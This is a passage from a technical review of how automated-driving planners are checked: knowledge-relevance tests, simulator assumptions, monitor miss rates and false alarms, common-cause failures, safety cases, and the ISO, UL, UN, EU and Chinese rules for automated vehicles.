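The procedure starts with a model that fails a requirement. Developers formalise the knowledge that seems to be missing and try to generate a scene that satisfies both it and the requirement. If they cannot, the two contradict each other, and the formalisation is probably wrong. Otherwise they retrain the model with the knowledge and run three tests:

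1. Does the new model follow the knowledge wherever it applies?
2. Does it still meet the requirement in every run in which the old model did?
3. Does it meet the requirement in all runs?

| Follows the knowledge | Keeps old successes | Meets the requirement | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The knowledge may be inconsistent, or the model or training unsuitable |
| No | Yes | No | The same, but more training may help |
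| No | Yes | Yes | The knowledge may contradict itself or what the model had already learned |
| Yes | No | No | The knowledge may conflict with earlier learning or the requirement |
| Yes | Yes | No | The knowledge is insufficient or irrelevant |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The knowledge is relevant in this scenario |

The other two combinations are impossible, since a new model that fails a run the old model passed cannot meet the requirement in all runs. In the fourth and fifth rows, the knowledge counts as partly relevant if the new model passes more runs than the old one. A simpler explanation for the third row, which Grundt and colleagues do not mention, is that the model did not need the knowledge.

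In the case study, a simulated car had to stop between 2 and 15 metres from an obstacle. The first version, trained without information about friction, passed on dry roads but hit the obstacle on wet and icy ones. The researchers then trained another version on roads with different levels of friction and gave it the friction value as an input. With less than half the planned training, this version failed the first and third tests, and the researchers concluded that it needed more training. After the full million training steps, it passed every run, so they classed the knowledge about friction as relevant.

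They also tried two misleading substitutes for friction. Accident statistics link rear-end collisions with poor visibility, so one version received visibility instead. It passed on icy roads in poor visibility and on dry roads in good visibility, but failed every run on an icy road in good visibility or a dry road in poor visibility. A version that received the speed of surrounding traffic failed in the same way. A test suite in which ice always came with poor visibility would have missed this problem, so testers should include scenes where such correlations don't hold.

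The results of the second test are less reliable. According to the paper, the visibility version kept all the old successes, yet it failed on dry roads in poor visibility, where the first version had passed. The partly trained friction version kept the old successes according to the text, but failed some dry-road runs according to a figure caption. If the caption is right, that version belongs in the first row of the table, where more training is less likely to help.

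### What the simulator assumes

The fully trained version's perfect score also depends on the simulator's physics. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, tyres can slow a car by at most about 2 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 230 metres to stop. The tests used speeds of up to 30 m/s and started no more than 100 metres from the obstacle, so no real car could have passed them all.

The simulated car could pass because the printed equations add friction to the braking instead of using it as a limit. On ice, the car can brake at 7 m/s² and gets another 2 m/s² from friction, so it stops within about 50 metres. The same equations would prevent it from accelerating on a dry road. The case study therefore shows how the three tests work together but is not evidence that the model learned to brake on ice.

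The requirement concerns only where the car stops, so it could not reveal this error. A friction check on the trajectories would have revealed it, since braking at 9 m/s² on ice is impossible. Engineers should therefore apply physical plausibility checks to the simulator as well as to the driving function.

Simulators also simplify perception, maps and other drivers. TrafficSignBench gives planners the signs directly, so its results don't include errors in recognizing them. Its background traffic follows a standard driver model with parameters drawn from recordings, so this rule-based test also relies on data. Kim and colleagues tested only 30 of Apollo's 80 possible changes of driving situation, partly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary information.

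Small simulator errors matter most when a result is close to a rule's threshold. Suppose a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, but the simulator overstates its braking by 10%. The simulated car stops in about 36 metres, so a plan that leaves 38 metres passes in simulation but ends in a collision on the road. Before relying on simulated verdicts, testers should repeat some runs on a test track, especially the close ones, and check whether the verdicts match.

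### Training and judging with the same rule

A model trained to satisfy a rule may learn to satisfy only its wording. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this kind of training in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They formalised three parts of the UK Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their model takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated expert driver in CARLA. Further training rewarded it for satisfying the rules and penalised it for departing from the expert's actions.

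On about 3,600 held-out images, the best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. After imitation alone, the model had broken the give-way rule every time it applied. The researchers also retrained this version with each rule left out of the reward:

| Rules rewarded | Give-way violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
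| All except giving way | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| All except safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| All except safe distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that including a rule in the reward mainly improves the behaviour it describes. The distance column supports this, but the give-way column does not. Give-way violations fell from 100% to 6.1% without any reward for giving way, and were only slightly less common when the reward included giving way but left out another rule. Much of the improvement probably came from closer imitation of the expert, since the average throttle error fell from 47% to about 20% during the same training.

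The give-way rule is also easy to satisfy without driving safely, because it checks only whether the car starts to slow down. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that brakes at 0.5 m/s² for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead satisfies the rule but still reaches the pedestrian at 48 km/h. This problem would not show up in the study, because the study evaluated only short predictions from recorded images and the model never drove.

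The same vision-language model supplied the scene facts for both the reward and the final verdict, so a pedestrian it overlooked would be missing from both. Compliance with the speed rule on roads the model labelled icy rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the paper describes the recordings as covering clear and rainy weather, so these roads may well have been wet.

A test written separately from the training rules gives better evidence. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with penalties for breaking six driving rules, then evaluated it with the scoring system of nuPlan, a public benchmark. On nuPlan's hard scenes, the collision score, which the planner had not trained on, rose from 87.0 to 92.1 (higher is better), while the progress score fell from 92.7 to 90.1.

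TrafficSignBench tests its retrained planner on new maps and shows that the planner's obedience to signs carries over to new places. But the planner had trained on all 29 types of scene, so the test cannot show how it would respond to an unfamiliar sign. Developers can also leave a rule out of training and use it only for testing, to see whether training on some rules improves behaviour that those rules do not describe. This works best if the held-out rule has the same purpose as a training rule but measures it differently. For pedestrians, developers could reward slowing down in training, then judge the test by how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was going.

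## Measuring how good the check itself is

A plausibility check makes errors, and a developer who relies on one needs to know how often. This means estimating the residual risk, which is the rate at which the planner makes dangerous proposals multiplied by the share that the check misses.

Suppose a planner makes one dangerous proposal per 10,000 hours of driving and the check misses 5% of them. One then gets through every 200,000 hours. But suppose 30% of the dangerous proposals arise because the perception software failed to detect an object, and the check uses the same object list. The check misses all of these and 5% of the rest, so it misses 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5% of the total. A dangerous proposal then gets through about every 30,000 hours, nearly seven times as often.

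Better rules would hardly help this vehicle. If the check missed only 1% of the other proposals instead of 5%, it would still miss 30.7% overall. If it could instead detect half of the overlooked objects independently, it would miss about 19%.

A planner that makes fewer dangerous proposals doesn't always reduce the residual risk. Suppose the check misses 5% of dangerous proposals, and retraining halves the number of these proposals but removes only ones the check would have caught. The check then misses 10% of them, and just as many get through. This is most likely when developers train the planner on the check's own rules, so they should measure the share that the check misses again for each new planner.

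### When the planner and the check fail together

An object that neither the planner nor the check can see is a common-cause failure. The more the two have in common, the more such failures are possible:

| What the check has of its own | Faults that can still defeat both |
|---|---|
| Rules only | Missed objects, wrong labels and wrong positions in the planner's perception |
| Rules and perception software | Dirt, glare, a sensor knocked out of position, late timestamps |
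| Rules, software and sensors | Fog, heavy rain, a mistake in the shared specification |
| All of these, plus a separate team and specification | Scenes that are hard for any sensor or any designer |

A separate specification matters because two teams can faithfully build the same mistake, such as a definition of "vehicle" that leaves out trams.

Many published checks share the planner's perception. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built takes its detections and planned path from the same network pass that produces the driving command. Its radar channel doesn't make it independent, because the planner uses that radar too.

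*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that compares a planner's path with the planner's own forecasts of other road users. The rule's alarms were precise when a forecast overlapped the path. In most cases there was no overlap, and the rule could not distinguish the riskier plans from the safer ones. A small network trained on the planner's internal signals and forecasts did better. In simulated emergencies, braking on the network's alarms cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A check can therefore be useful even if it shares the planner's perception, presumably because planners often have the relevant information but use it badly.

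*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-brake monitor with its own computer and a low-mounted lidar. The main system sends the monitor only the planned trajectory. In one set of simulations, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 cases. When objects suddenly crossed the vehicle's path, however, it braked for only 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%). These simulations tested the braking rule separately from the main system, so they don't measure how often the two would fail together.

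A vehicle with several sensors does not necessarily have several independent systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts a vehicle that needs all its sensors to build one picture of the world with a vehicle that has two sensing channels, each sufficient for driving. Only the second design has independence as well as redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on sensor errors being approximately independent to avoid a test of more than a billion hours, although they acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar.

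### Measured correlation between errors

If two systems each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, they fail together with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*². With *p* = 1%, that is once in 10,000 scenes if the failures are uncorrelated, and about once in 160 if the correlation is 0.6.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this correlation for pairs of small image classifiers and found values from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the network's architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters. It fell to about 0.25 when the networks were given images of the same digit from different angles, a rough stand-in for separate sensors. The researchers also trained networks to make different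 errors, but lowering the correlation substantially this way made the networks much less accurate.

These were toy images, so the values may not carry over to road scenes. But the two trajectory forecasters left the road on mostly the same bends, which suggests that driving networks have the same problem.

Testing can't easily prove that a planner and its check fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 scenes, and a developer wants to claim that they fail together only about once in a million, the correlation between their failures has to be around 0.001 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2.7 million labelled scenes, while testing the pair directly takes about 3 million. Developers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design and use tests to look for evidence against it.

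### How many failures a test needs

To measure the missed share, testers need dangerous proposals and not ordinary driving. The arithmetic is the same as for test miles, with independent failures in place of miles and the missed share in place of the failure rate. For a claim with 95% confidence, a test needs this many failures:

| Claim about the missed share | Failures needed if the check misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
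|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At most 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A simulator can produce 300 failures fairly easily, but collecting that many on the road is much harder. At one dangerous proposal per 10,000 hours, it would take 3 million hours of driving, or almost three and a half years for 100 vehicles driving day and night.

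Published tests are often much smaller. Yang and Wang (*Taming Silent Failures*, 2025) tested a temporal-logic monitor that checks whether a network detects nearby pedestrians steadily and with high confidence. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The 95% confidence interval for the share of failures it misses is about 1% to 21%. They also seem to have counted failures largely by the same rule the monitor evaluates, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

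### Where the failures come from

The 300 failures must also resemble the ones the planner will produce on the road. Suppose a check catches 99% of misplaced objects but only 60% of missed ones. It will catch about 80% of failures in a test set with equal numbers of each, but only 64% on the road if nine in ten real failures are missed objects.

Testers can take failures from road incidents, from simulator searches or from faults they inject on purpose. Road incidents are the most realistic but the rarest. A search can produce hundreds of failures with only a few causes. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced 520 failures of Apollo to 15 causes. Testers should count causes as well as failures. If the network misses a pedestrian for three seconds, they should count one failure rather than one for each of the 30 frames.

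Injected faults are plentiful but may be unrealistic. The threshold for the KI Wissen car check, for example, came from boxes that Vivekanandan and colleagues had displaced at random. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic set of 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. One routine delays camera or lidar frames by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres. Others combine faults, such as a cracked lens with condensation.

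The routines imitate the symptoms of sensor faults without simulating the physics behind them. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the four severity levels against real degraded sensors, so a check that catches 95% of "severe" faults might catch more or fewer on the road. The toolkit processes each sensor separately, so to test for common-cause failures, a tester has to coordinate the faults, for instance by adding the same fog to the camera and the lidar at once.

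### Deciding whether the check was right

Every test also needs a correct answer to compare each decision with. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to obtain it from driving logs. If the monitor let a plan go ahead, analysts can usually see from the rest of the recording whether that was safe. Braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that it was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked, which depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted.

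Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a check because dangerous proposals are so rare. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two failures, which gives an accuracy of 99.99%. But if only ten of those decisions required braking, the monitor missed 20% of them.

Salako and Muhammad also calculate how much an assessor's prior confidence reduces the testing needed. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor errs in fewer than one in a million decisions, an assessor with no prior evidence needs about 3 million decisions without an error. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the monitor meets a far stricter target needs only about 750,000. The basis for that prior confidence therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the test.

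Logs should record the type of each error, because leaving it out can make a monitor look better. In one version of the analysis, the most sceptical assessor accepts that a monitor good enough to meet its target might never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm then reduces to zero the confidence this assessor can justify, and no later run of correct decisions restores it. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor can return to 95% confidence after enough correct decisions.

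### A budget for false alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of one per million checks produces a false alarm about every 28 hours at ten checks a second. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have about 360 false alarms a day. If the fleet had one dangerous proposal per 10,000 hours, there would be about 360 false alarms for every dangerous proposal.

To decide whether that is acceptable, a developer can compare the crashes the check prevents with those it causes. Suppose half of all dangerous proposals would lead to a crash, and the check catches 95% of them. It then prevents one crash per 21,000 hours. If one in 1,000 false alarms leads to a similar crash through needless braking, a false alarm every 28 hours causes one crash per 28,000 hours. The check then causes three crashes for every four it prevents. To keep the crashes it causes below a tenth of those it prevents,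 it must raise fewer than one false alarm per 210 hours, or about one per 7.6 million checks.

*RESCUE* (2026) makes a similar comparison for monitors of robots that carry out tasks. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but its interventions did more good than harm only if its false-alarm rate was below 1.01%. The developers had set the threshold for a 5% rate, and the rate on new data was 7.25%. A failed robot task is far less serious than a crash, so these percentages don't apply to cars. But a monitor can detect most failures and still do more harm than good, and its false-alarm rate can rise on new data.

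Adjusting the threshold to miss fewer collisions causes more false alarms. When Xiong and colleagues allowed their monitor one false alarm every two minutes, it detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes. When they allowed one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Even one false alarm every two minutes is more than 800 times as frequent as one every 28 hours, so the monitor is far from ready to trigger emergency braking in ordinary traffic.

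Testers should report a check's missed faults and false alarms at the same threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this by weighing the safety a monitor adds against the availability lost to unnecessary interventions.

False alarms are relatively easy to measure because ordinary driving supplies the data. If a check runs for about 83 hours without a false alarm, we can claim with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one every 28 hours. Shorter tests can't support a claim this strong. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenes.

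### Carrying sensor uncertainty into the verdict

Many wrong verdicts come from uncertain inputs and not from a wrong rule. Suppose a car at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² and perception places a stopped vehicle 45 metres ahead. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so the plan passes. But the true distance could be anywhere from 41 to 49 metres, and the available braking anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². A check can deal with this in three ways:

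| Method | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | The shortest distance (41 m) is less than the longest stopping distance (44 m) | Reject |
| Probability | If each range covers two standard deviations of a normal error, the car fails to stop in time with a probability of about 4% | Depends on the limit chosen |
| Third verdict | The plan fails with the worst values and passes with the best (49 m against 36 m) | Unknown |

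A margin is simple, and it is safe as long as the stated ranges are correct, but it causes more false alarms than a probability does. A probability uses more of the available information, but someone has to choose the limit, and the standard deviations come from data.

An "unknown" verdict means that better measurements could settle the question. Before release, a person can review these scenes. While the car is driving, the cautious choice is to treat "unknown" as a rejection, since the car may already be unable to stop. Testers should report how often the verdict occurs, because a check can seem very accurate if it returns "unknown" in every hard case.

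None of these methods covers an object that perception has missed entirely, because there is no measurement to put a range around. Repeating the check also doesn't help when the error is the same in every cycle, as when a badly mounted sensor reports every distance 5 metres too long.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard limits the driving command at a red light and weights that limit by how confident the perception software is that the light is red, so lower confidence leads to a milder restriction. This is reasonable far from the junction, where the car has time for a clearer view. Close to the line it could be dangerous, because even a 50% probability of red calls for a full stop. If a car at 10 m/s must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, and 50% confidence halves the braking, the car crosses the line at about 25 km/h.

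### Scenes that no rule covers

Yang and Wang's monitor missed two failures, both because the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue, and no rule dealt with wrong labels. More test scenes of the same kind would have given a better estimate of the share of failures it missed, but the monitor would still have missed failures like these. Testers can find some gaps in the rules by recording how often each rule applies and which scenes trigger none.

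A complementary approach is to ask whether the planner has had enough practice with a scene. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, turn each scene into a knowledge graph of lanes, crossings and road users. They search it for nine patterns, such as approaching a junction or having a vehicle ahead, and count how often the same combination occurs in the training data. The score is:

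competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of times a combination occurs divided by a target number, capped at 1. Complexity, also between 0 and 1, rises with the variety of elements in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. If a combination occurs 600 times, the target is 1,000 and the complexity is 0.3, the competence is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. Scenes that match none of the patterns, such as one in what seems to be a car park, are labelled "unknown". These made up about 2% of the Boston scenes and 3% of the Singapore scenes.

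Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore recordings and tested it in Boston. Its errors were smaller where the competence score was higher, but the correlation was only about −0.1, so the score explained roughly 1% of the variation in error. The share of badly wrong trajectories was higher at middle scores than at the lowest ones. The researchers point out that a planner can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, for instance by waiting behind a stationary car.

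The nine patterns also leave out a lot, including weather and traffic lights, so a snow-covered junction counts as the same scene as a dry one. In the vehicle, the score would also depend on perception. If the network missed a cyclist, the scene would seem simpler and the competence score could rise. For now, the measure is more useful before release, for finding kinds of scene that need more training data or tests, than for deciding on the road whether to trust a plan.

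## Building the checks into a safety argument

A proof, a miss rate or a competence score covers only one part of the vehicle. Before release, somebody has to combine such results into a judgement about the whole vehicle, usually in a safety argument, which many standards call a safety case.

A safety argument is a tree with a claim about the vehicle at the top. Developers split this claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and keep splitting until a proof, test result or review can directly support each of the smallest claims. They also record each claim's assumptions, such as how hard other cars can brake. An assessor can challenge the evidence and the assumptions, and should also ask whether all the smaller claims could be true while the larger one is false.

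### One branch: rear-end collisions on motorways

The claim "the vehicle does not cause a rear-end collision on motorways" should be stated as a rate, for example fewer than one such collision per 10 million hours, because no test can establish that the vehicle will never cause one.

The vehicle could cause a rear-end collision by hitting the vehicle ahead, moving over too close in front of a faster car, or braking hard for no reason so that the car behind hits it. A safe-distance check supports only the claim that the vehicle will not hit the one ahead. Its false alarms count against the claim that the vehicle will not brake needlessly, so a more cautious check can strengthen one part of the safety argument and weaken another.

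The claim that the ego vehicle does not run into the vehicle ahead splits further:

| Claim | Main support | Needs test data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the gap meets the safe-distance formula and the ego vehicle responds as required, it does not hit a vehicle that brakes within the assumed limit | Machine-checked proof | No |
| 2. The monitor computes the formula correctly and in time, and overrules the planner when necessary | Verified code, timing measurements | A little |
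| 3. Perception reports every vehicle ahead, with errors in gap and speed inside stated bounds | Comparison with more accurate reference sensors | Yes |
| 4. The ego vehicle can always brake as hard as the formula assumes | Brake tests on the worst permitted surface with worn tyres | Yes |
| 5. Vehicles ahead brake no harder than assumed | Vehicle regulations, traffic recordings | Yes |
| 6. After a cut-in, the ego vehicle restores the gap without a collision | A separate rule for the grace period, simulated cut-ins | Yes |

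The plausibility check provides the first claim and much of the second. The other four still need data, but possibly far less than a test of the whole vehicle would. That test would need 30 million hours without a collision to show a rate below one collision per 10 million hours, by the 3/*r* rule. This would take 100 vehicles 34 years of driving day and night.

Suppose instead that the vehicle ahead brakes hard once every 100 hours, and the ego vehicle hits it only if perception fails to report it. Perception may then fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. At 20 encounters an hour, that is 15,000 hours of driving, which the same 100 vehicles would complete in about six days.

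These figures are illustrative and optimistic. They assume that perception is no more likely to fail when the vehicle ahead brakes hard than at other times, which may not hold in spray or dense traffic. They also assign the whole permitted collision rate to perception, although claims 4 to 6 need a share of it. And if each of the four claims that depend on data is supported with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. A real argument would therefore need more data, but probably still much less than 30 million hours.

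The tree also helps when the vehicle's software or hardware changes. If developers retrain the planner, the first five claims still hold, provided that the monitor and perception are separate from it. If they retrain the perception network, they need to check claim 3 again, and if they fit a new type of tyre, they need to check claim 4 again. They can then repeat the affected tests instead of all the test driving.

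### Six conditions for relying on a check

Other plausibility checks need similar support. Six conditions cover most of what can go wrong:

| Condition | Evidence | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rules fit the operational design domain | A legal or physical source for each rule and threshold; scenes that should pass and fail on every type of road in the domain | Alarms cluster in one kind of place, such as roadworks, or a near miss occurs while every rule passes |
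| Input errors stay within bounds | Comparison with reference sensors in all permitted weather; a separate rate for missed objects | A true distance lies outside its stated range, or objects first appear at close range |
| The check is independent enough of the function | A list of shared sensors, software, maps and training data; tests with faults in the shared parts | Both fail in the same scene |
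| A safe fallback exists | Verification for each type of road, including traffic behind | The monitor rejects a plan and has no verified manoeuvre ready |
| The implementation is correct | Proof or review of the code; timing tests on the vehicle's own computer | The on-board and laboratory versions disagree about the same recording |
| Somebody watches the assumptions in operation | A measured quantity, a limit and a responsible person for each assumption | Measurements exceed the limit and nobody revises the argument |

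A good result on one condition cannot make up for a failure of another. A perfectly verified program still gives the wrong verdict if its distance input is wrong.

Developers can never fully establish that the rules fit the domain. Salem and colleagues note that the operating conditions "can never be fully defined at design time", and give the example of a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult standing away from the marked area will let the vehicle pass, but a child in the same place could wrongly think they have right of way and step out. The safety argument therefore needs an allowance for scenes that the rules do not cover, and a record of how often those scenes occur.

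A safety argument that relies on a bound on input errors also needs to state how often errors exceed that bound, for example once in 10,000 encounters. A checker that accepts a gap only if every value in the measured range is safe can still be wrong when the true value lies outside that range.

Verification should cover both the checking program and everything that supplies its data. Even a checker generated from a machine-checked proof receives speeds and positions from ordinary software, where an old timestamp or a wrong unit can make a correct formula useless.

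Monitoring assumptions can reveal a problem long before crash counts do. Suppose claim 5 assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s². The fleet can log how hard those vehicles brake, and one reliable measurement of 9 m/s² disproves the assumption even if nothing dangerous happened. Developers would then have to raise the limit, which lengthens the required gap.

The European Commission has tested simpler warning signs on data from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation, the data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In a randomly chosen pair of one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead looked more dangerous in the crash about 88% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.883). For time to collision, the figure was 83%. Such measures could reveal a worsening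 trend across a fleet, but they would misjudge many individual events.

### Where the checks fit in the standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a detector can work as built and still fail to recognise a tram. The standard also covers gaps in the specification, such as a rule that doesn't account for children. Salem and colleagues point out that the standard requires developers to find these gaps but "does not provide guidance on how to satisfy this requirement".

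Formal rules can help a safety argument because writing them forces developers to make hidden choices explicit. Running the rules on unlabelled recordings can also reveal dangerous scenes that nobody had listed. Reducing the number of such unknown scenarios is a central aim of ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and treats wrong outputs from a trained component as a source of risk even if the software has no bug. It addresses training data, architecture, testing and monitoring in operation, and calls for an assurance argument for the AI system. A plausibility check can serve as a safeguard around the network or as a test of its outputs, but developers still have to justify the training data.

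ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the whole automated driving system. *Road vehicles*, from the British standards body BSI, gives its purpose as "guidance for achieving and demonstrating safety" at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the system drives but a person must take over on request, while at Level 4 it needs no such person within its domain. The guidance extends from design through testing to the period after release, and exempts systems already in development when it was published.

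Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, noted that developers can apply some traffic rules directly, such as the one for stop signs, but have to interpret others. The record of legal sources and thresholds described earlier would document those interpretations.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is the most explicit about safety arguments. Philip Koopman led the drafting of the standard and also led the criticism of the RSS formula. UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many hazards and pitfalls for the case to address. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in operation. For claim 5, one indicator would be how often vehicles ahead brake harder than the assumed limit.

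These standards mostly govern how developers work and what they must justify. An assessor who is told that a vehicle "complies with ISO 21448" therefore learns little about how many failures its plausibility check catches, and still needs the measured miss rate and the test conditions.

### What the law requires

The UN, EU and Chinese rules all leave room for formal evidence, but none of them lets it replace testing:

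| Rules | Formal evidence | Traffic law | Tests and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Can form part of the safety case, but is not enough alone | Compliance required | Simulation, track and road tests; reporting after release |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No explicit role; manufacturers must describe and interpret their own methods | Compliance required | Scenario tests; reporting after release |
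| China's GB 44721-2026 | Could support the safety file, alongside compulsory tests | A separate mandatory test is in draft | Simulation, track and road tests; monitoring after release |

Governments agreed two parallel United Nations regulations in June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States and China. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

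UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle obeys traffic rules. The safety case is central, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as "a structured set of claims, arguments, and evidence". Authorities can demand audits or further tests if they find the case unconvincing. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

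The required level of safety is that of a competent and careful human driver. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to demonstrate this, with no approach presumed better than another. A formal proof could therefore count as evidence. But Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's account, stresses that no single validation method is sufficient, so the proof would need to be presented alongside test results.

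The UN texts still have gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. Until amendments close these gaps, a manufacturer and an authority may disagree about what evidence is adequate.

**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. This paragraph describes the original text, which the Commission has since amended. The regulation states that the system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation" and requires "appropriate distances from other road users", but gives no formula for them.

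Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. They must also describe their methods, results and uncertainties. They could include a formal check in this description and report its thresholds and miss rate as part of the uncertainty.

Under the regulation, a vehicle performing a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to reach a safe stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. From 30 m/s, that takes about 113 metres. A monitor whose stored fallback brakes at 6 m/s² allows only 75 metres for the same stop. The regulation treats emergency braking to avoid a collision separately, so the developer has to establish whether the fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre or emergency braking.

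The required data recorder is also a poor tool for counting rule violations. It has to keep a record of an intentional lane crossing only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. A vehicle could cross solid lines every day without incident and leave no record of it, so developers who want to monitor these crossings need their own logs.

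Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the regulation makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment, because it assesses the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios and relies on surveillance after release to deal with remaining uncertainty. Plausibility checks could reduce this problem by catching some errors before release, but they cannot remove the need for surveillance.

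The EU will probably incorporate the UN regulation into its approval system soon after the UN adopts it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026).

China issued its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Levels 3 and 4 but excludes automated parking. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes a review of the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, followed by confirmation tests. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that companies must run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment.

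In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, says regulators now expect a company to explain why the vehicle is safe in its domain and to set out its arguments, data, assumptions and the remaining risk. A formal check can help with the arguments and makes many of the assumptions visible.

A second mandatory standard, open for comment since September 2026, would specify how to test whether automated vehicles comply with traffic rules. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would require an automated vehicle to pass such a test before it can be sold. The standard's drafters will face the problems described earlier, including vague words and lawful exceptions. The standard comes closer to a compulsory plausibility check than any other rule discussed here, although it would cover only the scenes in the test.

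The draft law would also hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving. A company that blamed another cause would have to prove it. Logs of rule verdicts and the inputs behind them could then serve as both legal evidence and engineering data.

### How much a verified monitor proves

If a verified monitor can stop every dangerous plan, developers may not need to prove much about the network that makes the plans. Lui Sha developed this idea for control software in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In Sha's Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over before a complex one can move the system out of its safe region, so safety does not depend on the complex controller being correct.

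The best evidence for this view in driving is Pek and colleagues' monitor, which kept the vehicle to safe trajectories even when its planner ignored other road users. If the monitor can restrain such a planner, a proof about a much better learned planner seems unnecessary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly use proof to exclude planning errors and tests to deal with sensing errors.

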